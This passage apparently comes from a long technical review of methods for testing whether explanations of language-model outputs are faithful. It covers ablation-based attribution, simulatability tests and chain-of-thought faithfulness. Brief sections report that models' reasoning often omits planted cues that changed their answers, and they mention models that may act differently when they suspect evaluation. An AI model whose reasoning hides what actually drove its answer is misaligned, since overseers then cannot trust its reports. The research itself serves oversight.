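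The evidence was weaker for sentiment. Paraphrasing the sentences that the explanations identified lowered the average negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the drop therefore came from paraphrasing itself, and without the random comparison it would have been attributed to the explanations.

All these results depend on the classifier, which Goethals and colleagues assume is good enough. If it labels short sentences as a flat tone, the method will explain why the summary has short sentences. The method also finds no explanation when a model's output shows the property regardless of the prompt. The researchers say the approach could extend to images, but they tested it only on text.

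### Separating an effect from chance

Log-probability scores need no repeated sampling, because the response stays fixed and the model computes its probability directly. Every method that generates new text needs repeated sampling, even with a fixed seed, because a single run gives only one of the many summaries the model could have written.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, measure the change against the model's ordinary variation:

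1. Generate k outputs from the original prompt and k from the changed one.
2. Measure how similar the original outputs are to each other, and how similar they are to the new ones.
3. Calculate how far apart these two sets of similarities are. This is the effect size.
4. Pool all the outputs, divide them at random into two new groups, and repeat the calculation many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

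In one test, they put an instruction to play a role before a medical question. Telling GPT-4 to act as a doctor gave an effect size of 0.22, within the model's normal variation, but telling it to act as a comedian gave 0.32, which exceeded that variation. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, apply the same idea to one word at a time, replacing each with words close to it in meaning. In one example, a model's legal advice was sensitive to a person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

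The test can detect only differences that affect the similarity score. If a changed death toll barely affects the score, the checker will find no effect however many summaries they generate. The results also varied with the embedding model. Older scores based on word overlap were less reliable because small changes in wording affected them strongly.

Testing many parts of an input makes false alarms more likely. To correct for this, Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For the forty sentences of the flood article, the usual 0.05 becomes 0.00125. Five summaries from each version would then be too few. Ten summaries can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so no p-value can be below about 0.004. The checker would need at least six summaries from each version, or 246 in all, and more to detect small effects.

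Goethals and colleagues ran each headline prompt ten times and counted a word as an explanation if masking it left fewer than five right-leaning stories. If a ten-word headline produced right-leaning stories 60% of the time and none of its words made any difference, each word would still have about a 17% chance of passing this test, so on average between one and two would pass by luck. Many of the effects they report, such as a fall from eight right-leaning stories in ten to none, are too large for luck to explain, but explanations close to the threshold need more runs.

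Chance variation also undermines a guarantee of attribution methods based on Shapley values. A Shapley value is a part's average effect over all combinations of the other parts, and these values should add up to the difference between the scores for the full input and an empty one. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that the guarantee fails if the model writes a new output each time the calculation needs the same combination. Storing and reusing the first result for each combination restores the guarantee but does not make the values more accurate, because each stored result may still be an unusual output. Averaging several outputs for each combination reduces that error but requires proportionally more model runs.

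## Testing input attributions for long texts by removing parts of the input

Checkers usually test an input attribution, such as scores for the forty sentences of the flood article, by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input to see how the output changes. But many attribution methods also use ablation to compute their scores, so a checker can easily test a method with the same kind of change that produced its scores.

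### How ContextCite computes its scores

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, starts from a finished response or one statement in it:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Toss a fair coin for each source to decide whether to keep it, and record the result as a list v of ones (kept) and zeros (removed). Delete the removed sources and compute f(v), the probability that the model now gives to the original response. Repeat this with new coin tosses, typically 32 times.
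3. Convert each probability p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, so it is easier to predict by adding up effects.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the entries of v to the logits. The weight of each source is its attribution score.

A score of 2 means that keeping the source raises the logit by about 2, enough to increase a probability from 50% to 88%.

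The researchers fit the weights with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because even long contexts usually contained few relevant sources, meaning sources whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The number of runs needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only very slowly with the total number of sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each.

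The 32 runs take about 32 times as much compute as generating the response. However, they can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the response.

### Two ways to grade the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues grade attributions with two measures. The **top-k log-probability drop** removes the k sources with the highest scores:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sources, Q)

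A larger drop means the method found sources that affect the response more. This measure does not depend on the ranking below the top k, so a method that puts the police sentence first and ranks the other 39 at random gets the highest possible score for k = 1.

The **linear datamodeling score** (LDS), which other researchers first devised for training-data attribution, covers all the scores. The checker draws m random ablations and predicts the result of each by adding up the scores of the sources it keeps. If τ is the list of scores, then

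LDS = ρ( [f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)], [τ·v₁, …, τ·vₘ] )

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. It equals 1 if the predictions put the ablations in exactly the right order.

A method can get an LDS above zero without distinguishing between individual sources. Suppose it gives all forty sentences the same positive score. It then ranks the ablations by how many sentences they keep, and ablations that keep more sentences tend to leave the response more probable. If four of the forty sentences matter equally and the rest don't matter at all, this method still gets an LDS of about 0.3. A checker should report the LDS that equal scores would get alongside the method's own LDS.

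The main evaluation used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The contexts averaged 32 sentences for news summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), 42 for questions that draw on several documents (HotpotQA), and 166 for questions about a whole Wikipedia article (TyDi QA). The models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. ContextCite competed with four simpler methods:

- leave-one-out
- the average attention the model pays to each source
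- the gradient, which measures how sensitive the response is to tiny changes in a source's internal representation
- the similarity in meaning between the source and the statement

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods on both measures, and more ablations improved it further. No method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, because it tests the removal of each source individually, but it needs a run for every source. Attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so a good result for attention on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. ContextCite also led in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. ContextCite's LDS was lower when the sources were single words, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

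These results show that ContextCite predicts the effects of deleting sources well from few runs. They are weaker evidence about what the model relied on when it had the full article, because both the method and its tests delete sources. The LDS is especially close to the method's procedure, since both measure the same probability on random subsets of the sources.

### Why removal can mislead

A random ablation in ContextCite deletes about twenty of the article's forty sentences. The remaining text may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The original summary might then become less probable because the article no longer makes sense, rather than because a particular fact is missing. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes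 visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

Redundant sources cause a different error. Suppose the police sentence and a hospital sentence both give the death toll, and "Twelve people died" has a probability of 90% if either is present and 10% if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of zero, because removing one alone changes nothing. ContextCite does better because about a quarter of its random subsets lack both sentences. An ordinary linear fit then gives each sentence a weight of about 2.2, which wrongly implies that removing the police sentence alone would lower the logit by that much.

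The problem gets worse with more repetition. If five sentences state the toll, each one's weight falls below 0.3. If ten do, only one random subset in 1,024 omits all of them, so 32 runs would probably show no effect.

This may have happened in one of the published examples, where Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and answered that he represented the Liberal Party. The highest score for any sentence was 0.04, compared with 34 for the top sentence in one of the news summaries. The article may have mentioned the party so often that no single sentence mattered, or the model may have known the answer from training, and either would result in scores close to zero.

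Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few ablations when fitting the weights, then using the held-out ablations to compute the LDS for that explanation. This can reveal that effects aren't additive, but it won't help much if the fact is repeated so often that the probability hardly varies. In that case, the checker needs to find all the sentences that state the fact and remove them together.

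Some tests try to avoid badly damaged inputs by blanking words at random, with probabilities based on their scores. In the version that keeps important words, a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this procedure is biased because a method whose scores average 0.5 keeps half the words, while one whose scores average 0.1 keeps a tenth. The first can look more faithful only because the model receives more of the text.

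Their correction raises every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each method so that every method's scores have the same target average. This preserves the ranking of the words and makes every method keep the same number of words on average. With this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words that are enough to preserve the output in tests on classification and open-ended generation. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but a text with blanked words is still unusual for the model.

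### ICE: random baselines and two operators

An intervention operator is a way of carrying out an ablation, such as deleting words or replacing them with others. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) argue in *ICE* that a faithfulness result depends on the operator, so a checker should use at least two. They also compare every explanation with a random baseline, which is the score of an equal number of randomly chosen words.

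Their test keeps the highlighted words, deletes or replaces the rest, and measures how much of the model's original prediction survives:

retention = (score with highlighted words − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

In the researchers' example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78 and gives an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". When they delete every other word, the score is 0.72, so the two words retain 0.22 of the 0.28, or 79%. When they replace the other words with words from other reviews, the model reads "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score is 0.61, so the same two words retain only 39%.

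To interpret these figures, Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random sets of two words from the review and run the same test on each. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, and an explanation no better than chance would get about 50%. The highlighted words have a win rate of 92% under deletion and 68% under replacement. They call the first result "faithful" and the second "weakly faithful", although both are above their 60% threshold for "faithful".

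The main experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English classification tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics, and whether one sentence follows from another (inference). The explanations highlight the 20% of tokens ranked highest by either attention or gradients. The table gives some of the win rates for attention.

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
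|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, long reviews | 84.6% | 80.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate of at least 55% as positive evidence. Switching between deletion and replacement changed whether the result met that threshold in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The most extreme case is Llama 3.2 on inference, where attention seems very faithful under deletion but worse than random under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, deletion and replacement give almost identical results, which is much stronger evidence that the explanation is faithful.

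Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on the shorter texts. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, by more than 20 points for both Llama models. The researchers suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded text, while replacement preserves its length. This matters for checking summaries, because an operator that raises the win rates of explanations on short texts may lower them on long ones.

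In the deletion tests, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of these were gradient explanations. In several examples, the gradient method highlighted the word "a" but not the adjectives that expressed the sentiment. The random baseline was needed to reveal these failures. However, half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, so their difference from chance could easily be noise.

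The random baseline makes an even bigger difference when the text being tested is a model's written reasoning. ICE and ERASER, an older benchmark that reports raw scores, gave different verdicts in 53 of 120 such tests. In 49 of those 53, only ERASER's verdict was positive. For example, one explanation got an ERASER score of 0.95 but beat only 19% of random selections. Removing almost any part of the reasoning damaged the answer, so a large drop didn't show that the explanation was good.

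For GPT-2 on short reviews, a third operator, which replaced words with a placeholder for unknown words, cut the win rate for attention from 59.8% to 12.9%. Rewording the instruction to GPT-2 also lowered it, from 72.7% to 43.4%. Testing with two operators is therefore better than testing with one, but even if the two agree, a third could give a different result.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful explanations matched the words that human annotators had marked as reasons on the inference task. They detected no correlation between this match and the win rate in any of the three models they tested, but the samples were too small to exclude a weak one.

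### Applying the approach to free text

ICE's main tests all use classification, with texts cut off at 512 tokens, so its counts don't measure how often explanations of summaries fail. Its random baseline and its use of several operators still apply to summaries, because neither requires the output to be a label.

For the flood summary, a checker could replace the label score with the log-probability of "Twelve people died". They would measure it with the full article, with no article, and with only the three highest-scoring sentences. They would then repeat the last measurement with 50 random sets of three sentences and compute the win rate, once with the other 37 sentences deleted and once with them replaced.

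Replacing parts of the input is harder when the output is free text. Sentences from other news stories might include the death toll of a different flood, which the model could use instead. Basu and Chakraborty reduce this problem by filtering out words that suggest a particular label, but a summary has no fixed set of labels to filter for. The checker would have to check replacements for conflicts with the statement under test.

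The size of the removed parts also affects the result. In a preliminary test on 50 school maths problems, Basu and Chakraborty measured how necessary parts of the reasoning text were to the answer. For one DeepSeek model, necessity was 0.13 when they removed tokens and 0.80 when they removed whole steps. A checker who removes only words might therefore reject an explanation that would pass if they removed whole sentences.

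### Following influence through the model's own text

ContextCite holds the earlier part of the response fixed, so it can miss influence that passes through that part, as with the repeated death toll. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context includes a person's birth year and the response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so deleting the birth year from the context barely affects the second.

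This becomes a serious problem when a model writes out long reasoning before its answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 8B find several facts in a long text, either answering directly or reasoning first. It answered correctly both ways. They then applied a standard attribution method and checked what share of the relevant input tokens ranked in the top 10% by attribution. That share fell from 26% with direct answers to below 10% with reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, the proportion of attribution that went to the reasoning itself rose from about 80% to over 90%.

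Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a method called CAGE to trace this indirect influence:

1. Use an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or in the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.
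3. Follow every path from the chosen statement back to the prompt. Multiply the scores along each path, then add up the results for each prompt sentence.

If the matrix A holds the scaled scores, the total influence along paths of every length is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The row of Y for the chosen statement gives the attribution scores.

Suppose "He is 34 years old" gets 0.8 of its score from "He was born in 1990", 0.1 from the context sentence with the birth year, and 0.1 from an irrelevant context sentence. Suppose "He was born in 1990" gets 0.9 of its score from the birth-year sentence and 0.1 from the irrelevant one. Direct attribution then rates the two context sentences equally, at 0.1 each. CAGE gives the birth-year sentence 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the irrelevant one 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

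Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five existing methods and tested them on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and up to 134%. The measure assumes that the model relied about equally on every original sentence, which may not be true.

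They also ran ablation tests on the maths problems, on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and on a task that involves repeating facts from a list. CAGE improved the result in all 120 comparisons. The average gain was between 11% and 16%, but some gains were tiny, such as a fall from 0.185 to 0.184, where lower is better. The tests removed sentences in only one way, by replacing them with end-of-text markers, and had no random baseline. The results therefore show that CAGE improves on the methods it builds on, but not how far either is from chance.

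Because CAGE scales the scores to add up to 1 at every step, it divides the full credit for a statement among the prompt's sentences even if the model invented the statement or recalled it from training. ContextCite can give every source a score near zero in such a case, so it is better for finding statements that don't depend on the context. CAGE also can't show that a sentence made a statement less likely, because it discards negative scores. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping them could make scores cancel out or grow out of control.

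To test an indirect attribution, a checker has to account for how the deletion affects the earlier text in the response. If they delete the birth year from the context but hold "He was born in 1990" fixed, the age will stay about as probable as before, even if CAGE's score of 0.82 is accurate. They could score both sentences together, which takes little compute but mixes the effects on the two. Or they could have the model regenerate the response from the altered context, which requires repeated sampling.

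### Faster methods

Tracing influence through every generated token can be slow. Pan and colleagues report that one classic gradient-based method can take more than ten hours to explain a 5,000-token response. Their method, FlashTrace, is over 130 times faster than existing methods. Within each part of the model's attention mechanism, an earlier token passes the same information to every later token, only in different amounts. FlashTrace first adds up those amounts for a whole passage, so it needs one calculation per earlier token instead of one per pair of tokens.

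It then repeats the process with the most important reasoning tokens as the new target, and even one repetition improved the results. The researchers caution that the scores measure how much information flows from one token to another, which is not the same as a causal effect, so they still use ablation to test the method.

FlashTrace follows only a limited number of steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sums over all paths, as CAGE does, for models that answer questions about pictures. In one example, the relevant evidence was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image regions, following only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and summing all paths ranked it 2nd.

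VTRACE takes about a quarter of a second to explain a response. Across six sets of questions, when the researchers removed the words and image regions that VTRACE ranked highest, the response's probability fell faster than with any of seven rival methods, including FlashTrace. The comparison didn't include CAGE or a random baseline. The test scored the whole response, so it doesn't show whether the paths to the final answer are correct.

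Even with a faster method, someone still has to choose what to explain. The method in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), an alternative to VTRACE, follows attention from the input through the reasoning to the answer. It requires the answer to be in one identifiable place, so it suits maths problems better than summaries. Its results may also become noisier with contexts of 16,000 tokens or more.

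*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations, tracing an assistant's reply back through its own earlier turns. On one set of conversations, the share of labelled source turns it found rose from 18% to 87% with two attention-based scorers. But the share also rose from 39.8% to 76.5% with a scorer based on similarity in meaning, which doesn't use the model's internals. Since much of the improvement is possible without information about what the model used, finding the labelled sources is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful.

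## Testing a model's own explanation by predicting its behaviour

If a model's self-explanation for opening the flood summary with the deaths is that it puts harm to people first, a checker has to test what this implies for other articles. The explanation has no scores to compare with the effects of deletions. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on such changed inputs. Early tests on language models used yes-or-no questions, so the observer only had to predict one word.

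### Scoring the explanation of a summary

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a new summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore check only whether the content that the explanation leads a reader to expect appears in the new output:

1. The model writes an output and explains it, either beforehand (chain of thought) or afterwards (post hoc).
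2. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, splits the explanation into units, such as "give the main event".
3. GPT-4 Turbo reads the explanation and writes new inputs to which it should apply.
4. The model under test writes an output for each new input.
5. Human annotators check whether each unit appears in the new input and in the new output.

A new input x′ is usable only if it contains every unit of the explanation. If e is the set of units and M(x′) is the new output, then

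precision = (number of units of e that appear in M(x′)) / (number of units in e)

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of usable inputs

Suppose the flood explanation has four units: lead with the harm to people, give the cause, quote an official, and describe what the authorities will do next. GPT-4 Turbo writes an article about a train crash that contains all four. The model's summary of it includes the deaths, the faulty signal and the planned inquiry, but quotes nobody. Three of the four units appear, so precision is 0.75. If three usable articles have pairwise similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, generality is 0.5. An explanation that fits only articles about river floods would have lower generality.

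Limpijankit and colleagues first tested GPT-4 Turbo's own explanations on news summaries and on answers to patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website. For the medical answers, they split the units into patient details, which had to appear in the new question, and suggestions, which had to appear in the new answer.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
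| News summaries | Post hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | Post hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The medical results are lower and also less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the news ones. In one case, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, though the explanation gave it as a cause. It also had trouble writing new medical questions. Annotators found only 52 of 90 usable, compared with 74 of 76 news articles.

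As a control, the researchers gave the model its original explanation as an instruction when it wrote the new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the low medical scores come from the model's behaviour, not the scoring. The control shows that annotators can recognise a full match, but not that a wrong explanation would score badly.

In a larger run, GPT-4 Turbo replaced the annotators. On news, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, and on medical suggestions slightly less well. Across three models, precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for news and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions. Chain of thought scored higher than post-hoc explanations on news for all three models, the reverse of the first result. The first study had at most 15 explanations of each kind per task, so its difference between 0.81 and 0.89 may well be due to chance. Much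 newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so these figures are best read as a first measurement.

### What precision misses

If the model gives a vague explanation, such as that it "included the main event and the important details", almost any competent summary of almost any article will match, so the explanation scores high on both precision and generality. This is a concern for the news results because the chain-of-thought prompt told the model to mention only "high-level, abstract, and generalized themes" and threatened a heavy penalty for being too specific. Some of the 0.81 may reflect what news summaries usually contain.

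Omissions don't lower the score either, because precision divides by the number of units in the explanation. An explanation with one true unit scores 1.00 even if it leaves out everything else that shaped the summary. The test also doesn't check the order of content, so a summary that mentions the harm to people in its last sentence would still match "lead with the harm to people".

Medical advice has the opposite problem, because a faithful explanation can score poorly. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a user has chest pain during exercise, and a model might suggest a longer warm-up. If the user adds that they just started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The new question still contains every detail the explanation mentioned, so it is usable as a test. The changed advice then lowers the explanation's score, even though the explanation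 may have been a true account of the first answer.

The obvious remedy for vagueness is to have an observer make each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. A vague explanation won't improve the second prediction, because the observer would have expected the main event anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design for questions about a fixed passage, but Limpijankit and colleagues report no score for predictions made without the explanation.

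### The dispute over self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses the two-step comparison and makes the strongest argument that self-explanations contain real information. It measures

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. A negative value means that the explanations made the observer's predictions less accurate.

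The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. A pair might be two heart patients from the same dataset whose records differ in at most two features, such as age. Every question had two possible answers, and five other language models acted as the observers. The normalised gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit to 42.8% for diabetes.

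Some explanations misled the observers. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Herrewijnen and colleagues are much more sceptical in *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper with no experiments of its own. They argue that a language model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision it is supposed to explain. Models can also write coherent justifications for wrong answers, and people find these justifications persuasive.

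They also argue that existing tests don't suit self-explanations. Many tests assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But since even a comma can change a language model's answer, a true explanation of one answer may fail to predict the answer to a similar input. Edited inputs may make a model refuse to answer, and synthetic inputs may contain hidden patterns that let the model pass the test for the wrong reason.

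*A Positive Case* avoids some of these problems by deleting nothing and taking its changed inputs from real records. It also estimates how much of the shortfall comes from chance variation in the models' answers. For two models, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached normalised gains of 77.8% and 91.0%, while the measured gains were about 35%. Chance therefore accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall in the first model and a seventh in the second. The objection about small changes in wording still applies, because the researchers did not separate the effect of the models' sensitivity to wording from that of poor explanations.

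*A Positive Case* considers an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, but Herrewijnen and colleagues want an explanation to reflect the process behind the model's decision. They leave simulatability out of their discussion because they see it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

*A Positive Case* replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements produced normalised gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. Another model could therefore supply most of the predictive value without access to the original model's reasoning, for example by using general knowledge of which symptoms suggest heart disease.

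The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points in all five families. The researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge. The advantage is small, but Herrewijnen and colleagues' account doesn't easily explain it. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning text that a model wrote before answering, although the Gemma 3 models don't write such text and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

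Self-explanations can help predict a model's behaviour, but better predictions are weak evidence that an explanation reports what caused the behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people act well. They concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness.

### Testing free-form behaviour one edit at a time

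*A Positive Case* leaves free text as an open problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing one behaviour in a free-form response and measuring how often it occurs before and after editing the prompt.

In one example, a user gave the model Gemma-3-27B a program with a function called randomNum(max, min) and asked for an explanation. The function's inputs were 10 and 2, which give results from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses the model wrote that the results range from 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently misled it.

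Their system, CHIVE, finds such cases automatically. It samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from real user conversations. A language model picks out an unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars. The system then turns the edits into claims of the form "this edit would change that behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points.

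These labels come from running the model. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as ground truth, because they expect many to be partly wrong or to miss a cause. They also filter out behaviour that changes for no apparent reason, such as a heroine's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a small edit. Their results therefore apply to behaviour with a fairly clear cause.

A checker could test the flood summary the same way, by generating 30 summaries of the version with evacuees but no deaths and counting how many open with the evacuees. But a checker who can run the edit doesn't need to predict its result. Karvonen and colleagues see the prediction test mainly as practice for cases where no clean edit exists, such as determining whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated.

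### Language models as the observers

Human observers are slow and expensive, so most of these tests use language models to make the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared human observers with language models. Observers saw a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, with and without an explanation.

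When 28 participants saw GPT-4's explanations of its answers, their accuracy at predicting its answers to new questions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. Sometimes they distracted people. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous.

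Language models gained far more, about 15 points on average for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one, though on a larger set of questions and with explanations from three models. Before it was given explanations, the weaker model was right on only 40.5% of one type of question, which is worse than tossing a coin. It could judge that the answer could not be inferred, so some of its gain may have come from explanations making it guess more often rather than predict better.

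The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, so it is a poor substitute for people in a study of what users understand. This matters less when testing faithfulness, because the correct answer comes from the model under test and any observer can reveal useful information. But the size of the gain depends on the observer, so two studies with different observers can't be compared directly.

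The choice of new questions also matters. In the human study, explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the new question added supporting facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the new question. Each figure comes from only 100 questions.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) also have a language model write the tests. The model reads an explanation of a game-playing program, proposes five changes to the state of the game, and predicts the program's next action after each change. The researchers then run the program to see which predictions were right. An outside model writes these explanations, but the same procedure could work for a self-explanation.

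Explanations from the best existing method led to correct predictions 20% of the time. Kim and colleagues raised this to 46% by splitting each draft explanation into claims, testing the doubtful ones by running the program, and removing those that failed. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running the program gave 18%. The gain may be somewhat inflated because both the method and the final test edit the state of the game.

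They also point out two problems with such tests. An explanation that describes a few simple behaviours may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. And on familiar tabular data, such as medical records, a language model may predict well from what it already knows about the task. *A Positive Case* uses such data. It compares predictions made with and without explanations, which removes some of the effect, but an explanation might still help by reminding the observer of general facts about the task.

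### Whether chain of thought mentions what mattered

Chain of thought needs a separate check because it can influence the answer. *ICE* ablates the reasoning text to measure how much the answer depends on it. But an answer can depend on the reasoning text and also be changed by something the text omits.

The usual test for omissions is to plant a cue in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". Faithful reasoning should describe the cue as an influence if removing it changes the answer, and not otherwise. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that one set of six cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, 35% of the time on average, and another set 16% of the time.

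Simple accuracy is misleading here. With the first set, an observer who always predicted that the cue had no effect would be right 65% of the time but would miss every case that mattered. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

The observer who always predicts no effect gets a G-mean of zero.

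Before any training, about 80% of reasoning texts reportedly and commonly let an observer correctly predict a cue's effect. Larger models did no better than smaller ones without training. Even at that rate, the reasoning may often omit the cue's influence. If a cue changes 35% of the answers and all the failures are omissions, a 20% failure rate means that the reasoning leaves out the cue's influence in more than half of the cases where the cue changed the answer.

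Planted cues are also becoming less useful, because stronger models often ignore them. In 2025, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". This partly motivated *A Positive Case*, which reached the same positive conclusion when it used chain of thought instead of explanations written for users. Hong and Roth found no clear advantage for chain of thought over post-hoc explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary conversations with no planted cue.

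### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If a test can score explanations, developers can also train a model to score higher. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes rewarding explanations that help an observer predict the model's behaviour, and notes that these can be useful even when the behaviour is bad. For example, a model might explain that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That is a poor rule, but an accurate explanation of it shows where the model will refuse too much or too little.

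Hase and Potts trained models on chains of thought that let an observer predict the answer to a changed question. When a chain of thought didn't allow this, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence. Training improved the detection of influence by about 35 points on planted cues, but improved predictions by only about 2 points on related questions without cues. The model learned to report cues that argue for an answer, but this didn't carry over to cues that argue against one. This suggests that it learned to recognise a type of cue more than to report influences in general.

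In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried two kinds of insertion, a single random word and an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer and for leaving out one that had not. Their score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero. If half the insertions change the answer and both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.66 means that the model correctly mentions or omits the insertion about 83% of the time.

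| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before → after | New datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, opinion | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3, opinion | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1, random word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
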